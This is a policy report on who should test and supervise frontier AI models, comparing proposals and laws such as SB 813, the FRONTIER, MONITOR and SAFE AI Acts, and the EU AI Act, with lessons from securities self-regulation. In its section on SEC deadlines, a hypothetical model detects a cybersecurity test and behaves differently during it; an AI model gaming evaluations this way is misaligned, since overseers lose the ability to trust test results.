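The agency would have more influence over rules than over people. It would approve every rule, and it could demand rules or write its own, combining powers that two existing agencies have. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's reliability organization to propose a standard on a given subject, but Thomas says it can't penalize an inadequate response. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the organizations it supervises. To keep a politicized agency from taking over the drafting, Thomas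 would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, make it seek public comment and give reasons, and let courts review disputes. The agency would also decide which companies have to join, because existing members would be tempted to choose in their own interest.

The organization's technical staff would write the tests, and separate enforcement staff would run them and audit the developers. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass them. A developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. The organization would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model, while the agency would focus on large fines and suspending models already in use.

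Companies that sell computing power would pay for all this through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the agency would approve the budget. No developer would pay its own evaluator directly, and none could easily cut off the organization's funding by leaving. The levy wouldn't fully separate the payers from the industry, since Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also build frontier models.

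Full supervision would require a statute. Thomas suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary version. Once CAISI had approved the organization's standards, the government could buy only from developers that followed them. This would be faster, but the organization would depend from the start on the White House, which the board is meant to keep at some distance.

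Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the day the agency starts work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under Hassabis's plan, nobody would have that power until the voluntary stage ended.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California has gone furthest in writing licensed verifiers into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law on auditors, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier, so it does not create the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

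The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to work out how it will designate IVOs. An applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the applicant has the expertise to assess AI risks, employs qualified people and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for failures including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

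The verifiers therefore write the tests, run them and judge the results, and the state evaluates the verifiers. The state doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but it must convene working groups to help identify standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A company can choose its own verifier and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

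SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, but a developer might do so to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Nobody can use the law to block a model, and the state must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any.

The bill was originally much stronger. According to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting their requirements. In a lawsuit over an injury caused by a certified product, the court would have presumed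 that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Under a later version, a new state commission would have written the standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Auditors would have applied two sets, a minimum set for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that went substantially beyond it. The final version has no commission, and the verifiers again propose their own methods.

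California therefore removed most of the legal protection that a private verifier could have given, and then removed the public commission that would have told verifiers what to test. This avoided giving a private company power over injury claims, but it left neither the private nor the public side with much authority. Some descriptions of the law are outdated. GovBuddy's summary of SB 813 still describes the law as creating the commission, which is not in the enacted text.

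AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and is mandatory. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor must give its signed report to the company it audited.

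The legislature weakened the auditor independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bars auditors from seeking or negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, but apparently allows job talks as soon as the audit ends. It also bars them from taking on an audit if they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

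Registration under AB 1405 mainly checks an auditor's conduct, while designation under SB 813 also checks technical skill. The two schemes aren't well coordinated. The agency's deadline for the IVO criteria is a year before its deadline for the registry, and an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law.

Connecticut has chosen to try licensed verification through a pilot program.

### Two versions of the FRONTIER Act

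Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. They had taken seven weeks to turn the frontier oversight provisions of their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill's requirements depended on the size of the developer. They included model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

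The bill's division of labor was close to Hadfield and Clark's. It held both developers and verifiers to a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", according to Fathom, a group that supports independent verification. The government would license several competing verifiers, who could keep improving their methods, and could revoke a license if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Since the verifiers would compete, developers would presumably choose their own. The government could also suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

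Almost everything here depends on what "adequate" means. Two verifiers could agree that a safeguard stops 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon but disagree about whether that is enough. Congress would have set the goal, but the verifiers would have decided, at least at first, what it meant in practice. The government could correct them by revoking a license or suspending a model, but both are drastic responses to a disagreement about whether a percentage is high enough.

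By early December, Trahan had revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up a system of evaluations and could block dangerous models. Independent verifiers would still do the testing. Hashim and colleagues consider this the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

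The clearest change is that the revised bill no longer overrides any stronger state laws. Critics objected strongly to how much state law the June draft would have overridden. By July, the sponsors had limited the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal system would cover, leaving matters such as child safety and privacy to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July version would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

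This moved power to the public side, but mainly to state governments. Under the July bill, a state that thought the federal verifiers were too lenient could not have relied on a new audit law of its own. The revised bill would let it require a stricter audit, so a weak verifier would do less damage. Much less seems to have changed between the federal government and the verifiers. In both versions, licensed outsiders do the technical work without a detailed federal standard to apply, and an official can stop a model.

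The bill may have lost some support because of the revision. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Even bills with bipartisan support had been moving slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

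### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless the government uses its power to intervene.

The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can properly review one model a month, and developers finish two. Under the FRONTIER Act, the second model could reach the public without a government review. Under the MONITOR Act, it would wait, and the queue would grow by one model a month. Waiting is safer as long as the regulator can resist pressure to speed up approvals. But with several valuable products held up, it would have a strong incentive to approve models on a verifier's recommendation without examining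 them closely.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation raises a similar difficulty because its federal approval requirement also depends on CAISI and on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A licensing law can therefore give a public body the final decision while private verifiers make most decisions in practice.

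### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory, which California declined to do. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The state doesn't license a special class of verifiers to perform them.

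This arrangement is simpler than an IVO market and guarantees that auditors will have work, but it gives the state less control over who the auditors are. In California, the agency can revoke an IVO's designation after a run of poor audits. A state that issues no such designation has to rely more on general law and on auditors' concern for their reputations.

The value of a compulsory audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. If an auditor measures a developer against the developer's own published framework, as in the first stage of Google's plan, the audit can show whether the developer kept its commitments but not whether those commitments were strong enough. This is still useful, because a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep its records in order and run the tests it promised. An annual audit will also miss a good deal, because developers change their models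 so often.

The federal government may require outside audits first, through the White House. In early December, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would give the technical work to the state. Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They later released a discussion draft for comment but have not yet introduced it as a bill.

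Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The arrangement resembles the "employee-like access" that Anthropic gave METR, except that the company couldn't choose or dismiss the evaluators.

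The draft also gives CAISI powers beyond decisions about individual models. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might report that a company had automated most of its research and that its safeguards were working. Even then, a public body could decide under the SAFE AI Act that the research was going too fast. The draft also gives courts a role by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

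The small size of the industry is a good reason to consider public testing. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Competing verifiers make more sense where there are thousands of companies to check. A government could put a team in each of the five laboratories, although Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of auditing staff suggests that the teams would be large. Public testing depends more than any other American design on whether the federal government can recruit as well as AISI has.

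Its timing is also a problem, because the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary would not have the embedded evaluators who are supposed to show when to use that power, and would have to rely on voluntary tests, what the developer reported and whatever the rest of the government knew.

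### The European Union

The EU combines private testing with a public authority that can run its own tests. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers. If those documents aren't enough, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts can trigger an investigation by alerting the office to a danger.

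The Commission can also fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need its approval before releasing a model, so in this respect the EU is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the MONITOR Act.

Outside evaluators get their role mainly from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, but the AI Office doesn't have to accept the result, because it can send in its own experts. California's agency can't check private evaluators' work this way.

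### The designs against the six functions

| Design | Sets acceptable risk | Writes the tests | Runs the tests | Judges the result | Can compel or block | Supervises the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body (proposal) | The body, through its pass mark | The body, at first with developers | The body, with federal agencies and National Labs | The body | Nobody at first; later, a required pass for the US market | A federal agency, not named |
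| Google's FARO, first stage (proposal) | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer | Developer; auditor checks that it followed its framework | FARO, for procedural duties | FARO, under a federal agency |
| Thomas's SRO (proposal) | SRO, with agency approval | SRO technical staff | SRO enforcement staff | SRO, with appeals to the agency and courts | SRO for lighter sanctions; agency for suspensions and large fines | Supervising agency |
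| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | No public limit | IVO | IVO | IVO | Nobody can block a model under these laws | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | No licensed body sets it | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | Independent auditor, once a year | State enforces the duty to have an audit | No licensing body |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | No binding federal standards | Mainly licensed verifiers | Licensed verifiers | Verifiers, then the regulator if it intervenes | Federal government can block | Commerce Department regulator |
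| MONITOR Act (bill) | Regulator, through its approvals | Regulator and verifiers | Verifiers | Regulator, using verifiers' findings | No release without federal approval | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Commerce Secretary | The government itself |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Developer, subject to the AI Office | Developers and outside evaluators; AI Office in its own evaluations | The same parties | Developer first; AI Office can disagree | European Commission | AI Office for experts the Commission appoints; otherwise mainly the developer |

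## How authority moved from private regulators to the state in securities and auditing

FINRA, the model for several of the AI proposals, has much less freedom than the private regulators that preceded it. In 1934 American stock exchanges could write most of their own rules and punish their members with little interference. Today the SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can rewrite any of them and can overturn its penalties. The change was faster in auditing, where accountants lost control of their own oversight in 2002.

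The functions of oversight are much the same in securities as in AI, except that securities regulators write rules and examine firms instead of writing and running tests.

### The shotgun behind the door

Before 1934 the law treated stock exchanges as private clubs. According to *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* (Jennings, 1964), a congressional committee found before the First World War that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) knew about price manipulation and took no effective measures against it. The committee wanted federal regulation, which came only after the crash of 1929.

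The first draft of the Securities Exchange Act would have banned floor trading, in which members of an exchange buy and sell for their own profit on its trading floor. John Dickinson, a Commerce Department official, warned that a government that tried to control everything directly could be overwhelmed. He admitted there was some truth in the charge that self-regulation was a way to avoid regulation, but he thought the government had too few people to do without self-regulation.

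Congress compromised by requiring exchanges to register with the SEC, enforce the new law against their members and discipline them for unfair dealing. The SEC could demand changes to exchange rules on about a dozen subjects, such as trading hours and commission rates, and impose them after a hearing if the exchange refused. But the law didn't clearly require exchanges to get approval for new rules, and it gave the SEC no way to review the penalties they imposed. The SEC could close an exchange for up to a year, but that was too drastic for ordinary use. The exchanges therefore still wrote most of the rules and examined, judged and punished their members, under SEC supervision and a broad standard of conduct set by Congress.

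William O. Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, compared the government's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". He hoped never to use it, according to Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. SEC studies had led him to conclude that professional floor traders, who dominated the NYSE's governance, were making price swings worse. When the exchange refused to change, he publicly warned it to reform itself or face direct regulation. Under this threat, the exchange had agreed by May 1938 to have a paid president, a professional staff and three governors representing the public. It kept all its legal functions.

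That year the SEC also took over the rules on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Most exchanges had adopted limits that the SEC suggested, but these didn't work well enough, so the SEC replaced them with its own rules.

Many brokers dealt directly with one another instead of on an exchange, and they had no comparable regulator. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC, which could strike those rules down. Congress expected direct federal regulation to require many more SEC branch offices and much more public money. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but members could give one another better prices than they gave outsiders, so most firms could hardly afford to stay out. By the end of 1962, 83% of registered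 firms belonged.

### The failures behind the 1975 amendments

For 30 years the SEC was, in Jennings's phrase, "a rather tame watchdog." It used its power to alter an exchange's existing rules only once. In the late 1950s, manipulation scandals broke out at the American Stock Exchange, which was dominated by specialists, the members responsible for trading in particular stocks. Investigators found that self-regulation there had broken down completely and that the SEC's oversight had been ineffective.

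Congress ordered a wider study, which the SEC finished in 1963. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), the study found that self-regulatory organizations naturally tended to protect their members and that their work faltered without the "pointed stimuli" of a vigilant SEC. The study still recommended keeping these organizations. The SEC became more assertive, and in 1964 it forced the NYSE to accept restrictions on floor trading by proposing to write them itself. Later in the decade, trading volumes grew too large for brokers to keep up with the paperwork, and many firms collapsed.

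The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 gave the SEC the final decision on both rules and penalties. Most new rules needed its approval before they took effect, and it could add to or delete from existing ones. Each private regulator also had to have at least one director who represented investors and the companies that issue shares. The private regulators still drafted most rules, examined the firms and made the first decision on whether someone had broken a rule. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes the amendments as a much more lasting change for the private regulators than the end of fixed commissions, which had seemed the more important event that year.

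Some work later moved from the SEC to the NASD. Since 1964 the SEC had been able to regulate brokers who declined to join the NASD, and by 1983 its staff was supervising and inspecting about 600 firms. According to Peirce (2015), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, the SEC decided that this was an inefficient use of its resources and that fixing the program's weaknesses would cost more money. Congress abolished the program and required the firms to join the NASD, which gave the NASD more power over firms that had chosen not to join. The SEC was willing to hand over the inspections partly because it would still review all the NASD's rules and have the final say.

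### The 1996 findings

The NASD also owned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market whose dealers it regulated. These dealers, called market makers, quoted prices at which they would buy and sell a stock, and they profited from the gap between the two. They could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks they used only even eighths. A dealer buying at $20 would therefore sell at $20.25 rather than $20.125, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead of $125.

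In a 1996 report, the SEC found that the NASD knew of evidence of this practice by 1990 but failed to investigate it properly. A 1992 memo told the NASD's senior managers that dealers pressured peers who narrowed the gap. When an academic study drew public attention to the problem in 1994, the NASD denied it and commissioned research to discredit the study. Under one agreement with an outside economist, the NASD could pay $1,000 to block publication of the research.

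The industry's influence was built into the way the NASD worked. Local committees of its members had to approve a disciplinary case before the staff could bring it, and then judged the case themselves. The NASD was aggressive toward firms that market makers disliked and much more lenient toward market makers who refused to honor their own quotes. It brought no formal cases against the larger firms for this offense in 1993, two in 1994, and 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned. The increase may have had other causes too, but it suggests that the NASD could have enforced the rule earlier.

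In the settlement, the NASD gave up the local committees' power to block cases and agreed to use professional hearing officers. It had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board, and it committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. Judging and punishing remained private functions, but industry representatives lost much of their control over them. Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner and NYSE director, argues in *Is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority a Government Agency?* (2007) that the reforms removed some of the "self" from self-regulation.

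### FINRA

The NYSE's chairman resigned in 2003 over his pay, and the SEC later charged the exchange with failing to police its specialists. Under SEC pressure, the exchange adopted a board on which every director except the chief executive was independent of its members and management.

The SEC was also reconsidering the whole system. About 180 firms belonged to both the NASD and the NYSE, so they had to follow two rulebooks and undergo two sets of examinations. In 2004 the SEC published a range of options, including regulating brokers itself. The industry preferred a single private regulator for brokers, with the exchanges still policing their own markets. In 2007 the NASD and the NYSE combined their regulation of member firms to create FINRA. The merger moved work mainly from one private body to another. The SEC had to approve it and largely dictated the makeup of the new board, though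 it didn't choose the members.

FINRA still does most of the routine work, but it has the final decision on very little of it. In 2022 it oversaw 3,378 firms and about 621,000 people, permanently barred 227 people from the industry and imposed $54.5 million in fines, according to *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Frank-Holzner, 2025). The SEC can review these penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to expulsions that took effect before such a review, and FINRA then changed its rules.

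### How a failure becomes a new federal power

Several times in this history, a scandal showed that the private regulator had protected its members. Critics asked why the SEC hadn't noticed, and Congress or the SEC responded with a new power to approve or review what the private body did. Because the private body then needed permission for things it used to do alone, its rulemaking could stall at more stages.

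The SEC was blamed most clearly in the American Stock Exchange scandal, when investigators criticized its oversight as well as the exchange's. In 1996 the SEC itself assigned the blame, but only after outsiders had exposed the problem. A supervisor in this position has good reason to want more control, because it may have to explain a failure to Congress, while few people will notice if it lets a private body act quickly and nothing goes wrong.

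Birdthistle and Henderson (2012) argue in *Becoming the Fifth Branch* that self-regulatory organizations are becoming quasi-governmental and increasingly distant from their members. They attribute this to scandals, whose effect they call a "one-way ratchet," to changes in how ordinary people invest, and to the interests of regulators and the compliance industry, which makes its money from rules. The ratchet describes the SEC's powers of approval and review well, since these have generally accumulated, but not inspections, which the SEC gave up in 1983 when they became too expensive.

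Much of this was reform rather than drift. Congress openly debated the 1975 amendments, and the SEC published its reasons for the 1996 settlement. Drift is more likely in the informal dealings between such decisions, as when the SEC suggests a rule and an organization adopts it to avoid something worse. Even a formal change can be hard to see afterwards, because when the SEC amends a self-regulatory organization's rules, the law treats the amendment as the organization's own rule. A rulebook that is legally private may therefore contain a good deal of text that the SEC wrote.

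### The SEC's deadlines, applied to an AI test

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days after publishing a proposed rule for comment to approve it, reject it or begin proceedings to decide whether to reject it. The SEC can extend this period to 90 days. If it begins proceedings, it has 180 days from publication to decide, and can extend that to 240. It normally can't approve a rule less than 30 days after publication.

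If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. Congress set these deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, replacing a first deadline of 35 days, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The SEC can also delay the start of the review period by returning a filing that doesn't follow the required form. It normally has seven business days to return a filing, or 21 days if the proposal is unusually long and is also complex or raises new regulatory issues.

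Suppose an AI self-regulatory organization had to meet the same deadlines, and a developer released a new model every 75 days, roughly Anthropic's pace between June and November 2026. On day 0, the developer releases a model that can detect the organization's cybersecurity test and behaves differently during it. The organization writes a replacement test in 30 days, and the supervising agency publishes it on day 40.

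| Agency's decision | Days after publication | Day the new test takes effect | Further models released under the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest normal approval | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| First deadline | 45 | 85 | 1 |
| First deadline, extended | 90 | 130 | 1 |
| Deadline after proceedings | 180 | 220 | 2 |
| Deadline after proceedings, extended | 240 | 280 | 3 |

In the slowest case, five developers on the same schedule would release 15 more models under a test that the organization knew was broken. The organization could run the new test in the meantime and publish the results, but it couldn't require developers to pass it. Revising tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, would make matters worse. If each revision took 240 days to approve, two or three would be waiting at any time, and the organization would be amending tests that weren't yet in force.

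These are upper limits, and a cooperative agency could approve a simple change in about a month. Even the slowest approval would take less time than many major federal rules do. But the agency is most likely to use the full time allowed when a test is technically difficult or a developer opposes it, and delay probably does the most harm in those cases.

The statute also has exceptions that an AI law could copy. A new interpretation of an existing rule takes effect as soon as the organization files it, though the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. An AI organization could get approval for one general rule requiring developers to pass its current tests, then treat each new test as an interpretation of that rule. This would work well for replacing a leaked question with one of similar difficulty. Raising the number of attempts per test from 30 to 300 would be easier to dispute, because a model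 that had previously passed could then fail. A developer that expected its model to fail would have a strong incentive to argue that the change was a new rule and needed full approval.

The SEC can also put a rule into effect immediately when investors need protection. This would solve the problem of the broken test, but the speed would come from the public agency rather than the private organization.

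Automatic approval protects the organization from an agency that ignores its filings, but it also lets through tests that nobody has checked if the agency doesn't have enough staff.

### Auditing

Public companies in the United States hire private accounting firms to audit their accounts. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised those firms itself. Its main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's quality controls.

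These peer reviews had a weakness, because a firm that criticized a competitor could expect the same treatment later. The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Weeks later, the accounting firm Deloitte published a favorable peer review of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron. In June 2002 another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, disclosed that it had misreported billions of dollars in expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month.

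The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register the firms that audit public companies, set auditing standards, inspect the firms' work and punish violations. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. A single statute thus ended the profession's power to write the standards and supervise auditors, whereas the securities industry had lost its power over several decades. Private firms still do the audits, and the companies they audit still choose and pay them.

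The PCAOB is formally a nonprofit corporation, but Karmel thinks it may well count as a government entity, because Congress created it and the SEC appoints its leaders. By the same measure, she concludes that FINRA is not one. The difference matters for AI proposals that describe both bodies as models of private regulation, because a law that copied the PCAOB would keep private evaluators but have a government-controlled body supervise them.

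In 2003 the new board adopted the profession's existing standards on firms' quality controls as a temporary measure, and it didn't adopt a full replacement until 2024. A public regulator can evidently depend on private standards for two decades after taking over the power to write them. That may be reasonable if the old standards are good, but it means that the statute's transfer of authority is weak evidence of who wrote the rules that auditors followed.

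In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that this would save money and remove duplication. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign.

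No new accounting scandal set off this attempt, so it doesn't fit the sequence that explains 1975 and 2002. Once a public agency appoints a board and approves its budget, abolishing the board can look like a minor administrative simplification. The SEC could also change the board's leadership without the bill passing.

### A failed purpose or a successful correction

Birdthistle and Henderson consider the shift toward government undesirable but largely unstoppable. If the point of self-regulation is to let people who understand an industry respond quickly, requiring a federal agency to approve their decisions removes much of the benefit. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues that federalization has made FINRA less accountable to the industry than a true self-regulator would be, without adding the controls that make a government agency accountable to the public.

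Critics of the arrangement disagree about what to do. The Heritage Foundation's *The Fifth Branch of Government Needs To Go* (2025) argues that the government should do the regulating itself. Frazier accepts that some federalization was justified but wants to avoid repeating it in AI by creating several specialized private bodies, each under an existing agency. This would limit how much authority moved to the state after any one failure, but it would do little to protect a biology evaluator from new controls if that evaluator failed.

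The other reading is that the system corrected itself. Congress decided in 1975 that self-regulation "should be preserved and strengthened", and in 2004 the SEC said the system was generally considered to have served government, industry and investors well. The SEC was partly judging its own supervision, so its opinion shouldn't count for much. The events of 1996 are better evidence. The NASD had the expertise to understand what its market makers were doing, and its staff had described much of it in a memo, but the organization did not act. The reforms addressed that failure by moving control over discipline away from the industry, while leaving the expertise inside a private body.

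The correction reading therefore seems more convincing for judging and punishing than for writing rules. The record gives strong reasons to keep an industry from vetoing cases against its own members, but weaker reasons to make a public agency approve every technical revision. Prior approval may still have stopped some bad rules that are since forgotten.

Private securities regulators remained useful after they became slower because speed was only one reason for using them. Congress also wanted private bodies to examine thousands of firms at the industry's expense, and FINRA still does that. That reason matters much less in AI, where there are only a handful of frontier developers to examine. If a private AI organization also had to wait eight months to change a test, one of the main reasons for creating it would be gone.

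## Constitutional limits on private regulatory power

Scandals explain much of the SEC's control over FINRA, but courts would probably require some of that control anyway. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a US constitutional rule, private bodies may exercise regulatory power only if they are subordinate to public officials. Congress therefore probably couldn't give a private AI regulator the freedom that stock exchanges had in 1934, even if it believed private experts would do the job better.

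### Two coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court considered a federal law that let the largest producers and the mine workers negotiate miners' minimum wages and maximum hours, which would also bind smaller producers. The Court held that letting private businesses regulate their competitors violated the smaller producers' right to due process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because private parties often have interests opposed to those of others in the same business.

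Under an amended version of the law, regional boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but only a federal commission could set them, and it could approve, reject or change the proposals. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld these provisions because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over their activities.

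Thomas counts the rivalry among AI developers in favor of a self-regulatory organization. Any given rule costs some developers more than others, so some member will always want the organization to enforce it. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court saw the same kind of rivalry as a danger to companies with less influence. Thomas's plan probably avoids the defect the Court found in that case, because the supervising agency would approve every rule and decide which companies have to join.

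### Expulsion and approval

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a broker challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through an expedited proceeding. In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits of the decision or the time to seek that review had run out (*D.C. Circuit Ruling*, by the law firm Stradley Ronon, 2024). The court granted a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Alpine was likely to win on this point.

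The court let the expedited proceeding continue. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, it treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC can't undo that. The three judges agreed about expulsion but split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024).

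The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that helps make phone and other services affordable. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set the payments. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work.

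The Court upheld the arrangement because the nonprofit was "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. Even if the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's recommendations, as alleged, it was enough that they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given."

### Horse racing

Under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, regulates horse racing nationally under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Authority writes rules on doping and racetrack safety, investigates violations and imposes penalties. Congress modeled the scheme on securities regulation, so the litigation over it is a fairly direct test of how the doctrine would apply to a private AI regulator like FINRA.

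The original law let the FTC approve or reject the Authority's rules but not modify them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the lack of power to modify rules made the law unconstitutional. It contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can amend the rules of the organizations it supervises. Congress then gave the FTC almost exactly the same power as the SEC's, in nearly the same words. Both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have since upheld the Authority's role in writing rules.

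The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider their earlier rulings in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that the new precedent made no difference and reissued its decision against the enforcement provisions.

The Fifth Circuit held that the Authority, not the FTC, was in charge of enforcing the law. The Authority could investigate, impose fines and sue without asking permission, and the statute gave the FTC no power to overrule its decisions about whom to investigate or charge. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but the court considered this "tail-end" review inadequate. Penalties took effect immediately unless an FTC judge or the commission suspended them. Someone under investigation might also settle to avoid worse consequences,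 and the FTC would then never review the case.

The Sixth Circuit thought review by an FTC judge, and potentially by the commission, gave the agency enough control. It also thought the FTC could use its power over the Authority's rules to restrict investigations or require permission for each case. Part of the disagreement is procedural. The challengers had attacked the whole law without waiting for a particular penalty, so the Sixth Circuit asked only whether the enforcement provisions could ever operate lawfully and left harder cases for later.

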